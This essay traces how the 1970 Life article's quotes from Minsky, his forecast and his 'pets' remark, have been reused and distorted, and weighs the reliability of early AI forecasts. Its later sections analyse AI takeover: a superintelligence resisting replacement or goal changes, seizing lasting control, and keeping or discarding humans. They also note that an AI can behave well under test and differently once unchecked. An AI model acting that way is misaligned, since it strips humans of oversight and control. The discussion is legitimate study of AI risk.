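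Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists is the best check on what less famous researchers thought. Of those who answered, 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent chose longer. The forecast "give us 15 years" would fall in the first group. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Grace counts 63 answers with a median of 50 years, longer than the median in almost every later survey she knew of.

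The 42 percent who chose the longest option in Michie's poll turned out to have made the safest forecast, since fifty years from the poll was 2022, but they are rarely quoted. Grace cautions that Michie seems to have offered only five answers, so some people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up. Even so, the poll makes it hard to treat the Life forecast of three to eight years as typical. That forecast was also shorter than the other timetables for human-level machines that Muehlhauser quotes from the period.

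### What one failed forecast can show

Suppose journalists in 1970 could have quoted any of 100 researchers, and that each had a 5 percent chance of being the sort of person who makes wild forecasts. The chance that at least one of them was that sort of person is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

or more than 99 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, it would be practically 100 percent. Somebody who searches the record and finds one wild forecast has therefore learned almost nothing about whether such forecasts were rare or common, because the search would have succeeded either way. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real for anyone who argues from a single quotation.

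Minsky was a leader of the field, so a reckless forecast from him would be better evidence about AI predictions than one from a random researcher. But this also makes it more important to know whether he said it. If Darrach left out a condition Minsky had stated, the forecast is better evidence about magazine writing than about how well AI researchers predict.

Selection in what was published and retold made the problem worse. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers contain no estimate of when human-level machines would arrive, and he suspects that skeptical researchers had less reason than optimists to write about dates. Later writers choose from what was published, and a forecast that a machine would play office politics by 1978 is much more entertaining to retell than a questionnaire answer of "more than 50 years".

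Even a collection of forecasts made for research can be lopsided. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts that contractors had gathered with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Just three dated from 1971 to 1992. Muehlhauser declined to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection.

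Critics also made mistakes, though people remember them less well. In his essay complaining about the press, Weizenbaum wrote that physicians and chemists would perhaps converse with computers in natural language by the end of the 1970s. If he meant free conversation, he was decades too early. Dreyfus erred in the other direction. He argued in 1972 that a machine would need a body to be at home in the world, and therefore to use natural language, but language models now hold conversations without one.

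Dreyfus had a complaint similar to Minsky's. In a note to his 1972 book, he protested that Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* misquoted him as saying that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. In 1965 he had written only that no chess program could do so yet. Toffler had turned a statement about the present into a prediction, which was much easier to ridicule.

Forecasts in a fair record would have to be chosen by who made them and when, and the forecasters would have to be picked before anyone knew the outcome. The record would keep the exact words and any conditions, and it would include long timetables, refusals to name a date and predictions that something was impossible. Each forecast would need a clear description of what would count as success and, ideally, a probability. Michie's poll comes closest among the early evidence, but he does not seem to have asked how confident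 people were.

The skeptics have a much stronger case without the Life article. Simon's chess prediction and Minsky's 1967 statement are in their own words, and both were far too optimistic. Patrick Winston of MIT gave a reason for such exaggeration when he told Fortune in 1982 that, when money was scarce, the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The same Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, describes a "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and assume that extending the same approach will produce a useful thinking machine. Seeing Shakey use a ramp could easily have led people to make this mistake.

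The selection problem also supports the skeptics' case. Grace notes that public statements about AI tend to be more optimistic than surveys. If this is still true, people who learn about AI from interviews and company announcements are hearing from the more optimistic part of the field and have good reason to discount what they hear. This is a weaker reason to discount a survey or a forecast that lays out its evidence.

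Dreyfus took the argument from failure further. Anyone willing to accept evidence, he wrote in 1972, "has only to look at the predictions and the results", and he compared AI researchers to alchemists who had spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. In a later reply to a reviewer, he conceded that "merely cataloguing the failures of AI" does not prove intelligent machines impossible. By 1992 he attributed the failure to the method of building intelligence from facts and rules, and he welcomed the revival of neural networks, which learn from examples, as a more promising approach. Today's language models descend from those networks, so the older method's poor record is weak evidence of how far the newer one can go.

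A late forecast can still come true. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and one did in 1997, after forty. People were right to doubt his deadline, but it would have been wrong to conclude in 1967 that a computer would never win. The missed deadline also gave no indication of how much longer it would take.

Looking at the research would have helped more. Muehlhauser guessed that if he had studied the field for fewer than fifteen hours in the 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than forty hours, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's view, especially if he had found Dreyfus's 1965 report, which he thinks was largely right about the methods of its day. He admits that he cannot know this, because he read the report already knowing how the next fifty years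 went. But his guess suggests that a careful outsider in 1970 could have doubted the forecast by asking what the programs could do, even without a record of earlier failures.

### The five tests in late 2026

The machine forecast in Life was supposed to read Shakespeare, tell a joke, have a fight, play office politics and grease a car. AI models now do the first two, though people disagree about how good the jokes are, and they can keep up a quarrel, if that counts as a fight. Office politics has no standard test, but the Remote Labor Index measures office work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported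 a score of 41.3 percent for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Most of the projects still fell short, but a paid professional is a harder standard than the average person in the forecast. That year's progress would have badly surprised anyone who routinely discounted predictions of rapid progress. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it doesn't measure whether a robot could grease an unfamiliar car. Simon had listed this kind of rough manual work among the jobs where people would keep their advantage longest.

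## How has the remark about pets been used in writing on AI risk?

The pets remark gives no date, so the passing of 1978 did not prove it wrong. People still quote it, mostly as a warning or a joke, though one magazine interpreted it as a boast. At least two well-known engineers have since made a similar comparison. A few writers on AI risk have asked whether machines would want to keep people, and whether people should be glad if they did.

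### Butler's horses and dogs

The comparison of humans to pets was more than a century old by 1970. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer later known as a novelist. Butler described machines as a form of life that was evolving much faster than plants and animals. He wrote that man would in time be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people might live better domesticated by machines than in their wild state, since owners have good reason to look after their animals, but he ended the letter by calling for war to the death against machines.

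Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after a scholar warned that machines would come to rule them. The scholar concedes that the machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to build and maintain them. This gives the machines a reason to keep people, which the pets remark does not. They would lose that reason once they could build and repair one another, as the men at Project MAC expected them to.

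Minsky may have read Butler, but the resemblance doesn't show that he borrowed the idea. Anyone who imagines a species more capable than people is likely to think of how people treat animals.

### The remark in later writing

Most later uses are short. Wikiquote's page on Minsky gives the three sentences as Life printed them, from "Once the computers got control" to "pets", and cites page 68 of the issue. KGB Report's blog post *Quotes of the day* (2014) includes the same three sentences in a list of about thirty sayings by Minsky. The pets remark reads as a wisecrack there, alongside others such as his bet that the human brain is a kludge and his view that an ethicist is someone who sees something wrong with whatever you have in mind.

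The quotation site Quotewise is more misleading because it presents the forecast, the pets remark and Minsky's complaint about the Pentagon as a single speech, with only ellipses to mark the gaps. The ellipsis after the forecast replaces most of Darrach's article, including the statement that people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of vital systems. Without that passage, Minsky seems to predict that machines will reach human level by 1978 and take over within about a year of doing so.

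American Heritage changed both the wording of the remark and its point. It used an unsourced version, in which computers won't even keep us as pets within ten years, to show how "cocky" Minsky was. The remark is an odd example of cockiness, because Minsky was saying that machines wouldn't want him even as a pet. The magazine was careless elsewhere too, dating Winograd's program about colored blocks to 1965, several years too early.

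The undated blog post *This week in The History of AI* describes the robot incorrectly but explains the remark more accurately, as a warning not to let intelligent computers control vital systems. Life reported that Minsky and Papert held a similar view.

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, makes the most serious use of the remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He opens with all three sentences, introduces Minsky as a founding father of the field, and argues against creating superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking). He writes that Minsky "famously replied" with these words when asked about humanity's future relationship with computers, but the Life article includes no such question.

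| Date | Where | Wording | Purpose | Notes that Minsky disputed the article? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Heading in Darrach's article | Last sentence only | To catch the reader's eye | Too early |
| 2001 | American Heritage | "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets" | Example of overconfidence | No |
| 2014 | KGB Report | All three sentences, accurate | One witty saying among many | No |
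| 2023 | Sparrow | All three sentences, accurate | Warning from a founder of the field | No |
| Undated | Wikiquote | All three sentences, accurate, with page number | Reference | No |
| Undated | Quotewise | Joined to the forecast and the Pentagon complaint | Quotation for reuse | No |
| Undated | *This week in The History of AI* | Last sentence only, after the forecast | Warning about vital systems | No |

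Leaving out the dispute matters most for Quotewise and the history blog, because they also quote the forecast, the part that Minsky is known to have denied. Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on whether Darrach made up the remark about pets, because it concerns the situation the remark describes. But a single magazine article isn't enough evidence for "famously replied", and "Life quoted him as saying" would have been more accurate.

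### Shannon's dogs and Wozniak's steak

Claude Shannon often appears beside Minsky in collections of this kind. In an interview published as *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), Liversidge asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and added that sometime in the future "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". A slightly different version of the interview appeared in Omni magazine in August 1987.

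The popular version also has Shannon say that he is rooting for the machines, which he said earlier in the interview about something else. Liversidge had asked whether it depressed him that chess computers were getting so strong, and Shannon replied that he had always been on the machines' side. Somebody later put the two answers together in reverse order. Fehlinger (2001) forwarded the combined quotation to a mailing list days after Shannon's death, in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*. TechRadar has since run it as a quote of the day, with the two halves joined by "and", and presented it as a warning about superintelligent AI.

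Shannon, then seventy, was talking about friendship and games and didn't mean his comparison as a warning. The wording in Wikiquote's *Claude Elwood Shannon* differs slightly from Liversidge's text, but in both he mentions dogs in answer to a question about friendship. His comparison is also closer to Butler's than to the pets remark, because it describes how two species would relate to each other and doesn't mention luck or survival.

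Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak took a more cheerful view, telling a technology conference in Austin in June 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet", with somebody always looking after them. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, the idea had come to him a few years earlier, and he had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night on the principle of "do unto others". Fortune (2015) reports that the thought of machines in charge had scared him at first, but that he had come to expect it to turn out well for people, hundreds of years in the future.

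Wozniak gave two reasons for his confidence. The first was that smart machines would realize they needed people, which is Butler's reason and has the same weakness. The second was that machines would know they had to preserve nature, which includes people. But people have long known that they ought to preserve nature and have still driven many species to extinction.

### Would machines have a reason to keep people?

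The pets remark, taken seriously as a claim about the future, could come true only if machines gained control and kept it, wanted something that living people provide, and had no better way of getting it.

Writers on AI risk often assume that a superintelligence, once it exists, would have lasting control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing what it wants. But a review in Lawfare lists as an open question whether a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of people) would succeed in overthrowing humanity. In Life, Minsky also skips the question of whether computers would take control and starts from the point at which they have already "got control".

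If machines did keep humans, people's work might be worth something to them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a machine that is stronger than people, doesn't share their aims and is free to rob them. When several such machines compete, people can flee from the greediest, which limits how much any one machine takes. Even when people have nowhere to go, the machine takes only part of what they make, because people can threaten to produce no more than they need to stay alive.

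A simple calculation shows why restraint could pay. Suppose people would make 100 units of goods if left alone, and cut their output by the same percentage that the machine takes. If the machine takes a share *t* of what they still make, it collects

100 × *t* × (1 − *t*)

The machine gets 9 units by taking 90 percent, 25 by taking half, and nothing by taking everything. These numbers are invented, but any machine whose gains follow the same pattern would get more by leaving people something.

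But the machine could also do without people. They use land, energy and materials, and if they produced 25 units from resources that machines could turn into 30, the machine would gain by replacing them. The comparative advantage that Simon counted on wouldn't necessarily save them, because they might not earn enough from what they sold to feed themselves. Horses are a discouraging precedent, because their number in America fell steeply once tractors and trucks took over their work. Most were never replaced, though owners kept many of the rest for pleasure, somewhat like pets.

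People might still have skills that machines would want to trade for. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* lists jobs that people would gladly give to ants, such as cleaning out pipes, chasing other insects off crops and mending things in cramped spaces. Humans can't take most of these services by force, and they can't bargain for them because they can't talk to ants. Machines could talk to people. But the argument works only as long as machines haven't built something better for the job. People would probably stop wanting to hire ants if they could buy a good enough ant-sized robot.

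People seldom keep pets for the work they do. They want company or enjoy looking after something, and a machine might conceivably want people around for similar reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known recent case against relying on this. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, discusses the possibility but doesn't mention Minsky.

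Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI could easily end up with a few humanlike drives, such as curiosity or an urge to conserve things, but they deny that this would do people much good. An AI with an urge to conserve might preserve a version of humanity edited to suit itself, just as conservationists might remove deadly mosquitoes and agonizing parasites from nature if they could. They argue that an AI could achieve almost any purpose more efficiently by some means other than flourishing people, so happy people in a "terrarium" would be a narrow and unlikely outcome.

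The history of pets supports the argument that a machine keeping people for its own enjoyment might alter them to suit its preferences. People who wanted the company of wolves bred them into dogs over thousands of years. Some breeds can hardly breathe, and many owners today have their dogs sterilized.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), like Darrach's article, describes a machine that need not be malicious. It compares the machine to builders who destroy an anthill because they don't care enough about it to reroute a new motorway.

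### Sparing people as a small expense

One reply is that leaving people alone would cost a very powerful machine next to nothing. Sunlight gives an idea of the price. The Earth catches only the light that falls on its disk, while the sun shines in every direction, so the Earth's share of the total is

(*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where *R* is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometers, and *d* is its distance from the sun, about 149.6 million kilometers. A machine that had captured all the rest of the sun's output could leave the Earth its daylight by giving up less than one part in two billion.

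Keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of a machine's resources only if it already controlled most of the solar system. While it was still confined to the Earth, people would be using much of the land and energy that it needed to expand. And a machine that placed no value at all on human life would have no reason to give up even a billionth of its resources to preserve it.

The disagreement is about whether machines would care about people a little. Optimists can point out that people, the only minds of this kind anyone has observed, care somewhat about weaker creatures and spend far more than a billionth of their income on them. Developers also train AI models on human writing, which is full of praise for kindness, and reward the models for treating people well, and some of the effect of this training might last.

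Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would pick up values from their surroundings as humans do. They suspect that humans do this because of peer pressure and a tribal past, which AIs don't share. Even if an AI acquired a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", they think its other preferences would distort it. They give several examples, which they stress are not predictions. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

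These examples are less persuasive than the argument about motives. Somebody who wants to help usually stops when the other person objects, and people, unlike nematodes, could object in words. It would be peculiar for an AI to care what people wanted but never listen to their complaints. Such an AI is possible, since developers don't yet know how to give a machine exactly the values they intend, but the examples don't show that this kind of care is the most likely.

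Human behavior toward animals is mixed evidence for either side, since people keep dogs as companions but keep many more chickens for food. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses this behavior as a model for what a superintelligence might do, and lists companionship alongside domestication, experimentation and consumption.

Keeping humans as pets is also a rather specific outcome. A machine that cared nothing for people would have no reason to keep them as pets, and one that respected them would presumably let them run their own lives. A machine that kept them as pets would have to be fond of them but give little weight to their wishes about their own future. People feel this way about dogs, so such a mind is clearly possible, but nothing in the debate so far shows that it is common.

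### Would a kind owner be enough?

Bostrom's usual definition of an existential risk, from 2002, covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A comfortable life as pets could qualify under the second part if the machines never gave control back. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* quotes Bostrom on a related danger, a "false utopia" that people might judge desirable at the time even though they had permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that confining humanity to a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with life.

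Sparrow objects on different grounds. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom freedom means more than the absence of interference. In Pettit's account, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without having to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. The domination exists even if the power is never used. For example, a dog that is allowed to roam the house still depends on its owner's permission.

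Sparrow's objection applies even to a kind machine. He considers a friendly AI that would act as an executive, asking people what they wanted and carrying out their decisions. He argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, at least as its theorists describe it. They would have a strong incentive to flatter it, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

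The hardest case for him is a machine that is certain never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, but insists that people would remain unfree as long as the machine could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the machine were unable to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Anyone who did might also permanently fix a mistaken idea of human interests in place.

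*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on an online forum, gives a less worrying account of life under a superintelligence. It argues that people already live entirely within the laws of physics, which don't coerce anybody's will, and that weaker minds could likewise make their own decisions in a world that a superintelligence had arranged. It adds that if the superintelligence chose to keep humanity at all, it could do so as well as the resources it set aside allowed. Sparrow could easily answer that an owner, unlike the laws of physics, can change how it treats people.

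His standard is demanding, though, and many people might accept some domination in return for an end to disease and poverty. He grants that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should recognize the prospect as a threat. He also suggests, less convincingly, that researchers on friendly AI overlook the issue partly because rich technology companies and investors fund them. Their funding might explain the oversight, but it doesn't affect whether he is right about freedom.

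*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* proposes a test that a superintelligence would pass if it recognized what is wrong with "domesticating" people, for instance by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy, and avoided doing so. This comes closer to Sparrow's concern than a test of kindness alone would. But people would still be relying on the machine's conscience, and good behavior during a test is limited evidence of how a machine would behave once nobody could stop it.

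### "If we're lucky"

Unlike most writers who quote the remark, Sparrow discusses its opening words, "If we're lucky." He argues that people should avoid needing luck to survive, partly because luck runs out and partly because anyone who lives only as long as another allows it is already a slave.

The phrase about luck also places becoming pets among the better outcomes of machine control. The remark gives no figures, but suppose for illustration that there is a 10 percent chance that machines take lasting control, and a 20 percent chance that they keep people as pets if they do. The chance of becoming pets is then 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance that machines take control and do something else. Calling pets the lucky result implies that much of that 8 percent is worse.

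Without "if we're lucky", the sentence means only that machines might decide to keep people as pets. A listener could find that insulting, funny or, like Wozniak, rather comforting, and would have no reason to think about extinction. American Heritage's version omits both "if we're lucky" and "might" and adds a deadline, which turns a remark about the best people could hope for after losing control into a failed prediction.

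### Meat and intelligent life

Minsky's comment that the brain is a computer "made out of meat" has lasted mainly in a shorter form that Life never printed. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, writes that Minsky "once referred to the brain as a 'meat machine'", and uses the phrase to show how sure AI researchers were that thought is a kind of computation. He adds that some enthusiasts had begun to call the brain's circuitry "wetware". Neither Johnson nor Weizenbaum, who had attacked the phrase "meat machine" in 1972, relied on the Life article for it.

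The two versions differ in tone. In Life, the brain is a computer that "happens to be" made out of meat, which implies that another material would do as well. "Meat machine" lacks that implication and is closer to an insult, which may be why it appealed to critics as well as admirers.

Later writers on AI risk have used the remark about pets, but none is known to have taken up Quillian's remark that his loyalties would go to intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise". Others have reached similar opinions independently. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". They also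 repeat a New York Times account of an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans over digital life.

Quillian was milder than Sutton, since he spoke of choosing sides only if people and machines couldn't work together. Bostrom's definition leaves some room for Quillian's choice, because machines that people built would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth. If those machines flourished, a future with humans as their pets might not count as an existential catastrophe.

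Yudkowsky and Soares partly share this outlook. They say that they care about minds of any kind, whether these run on neurons or transistors, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they object that a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. A person with Quillian's loyalties could therefore side with machines that turned out not to be conscious.
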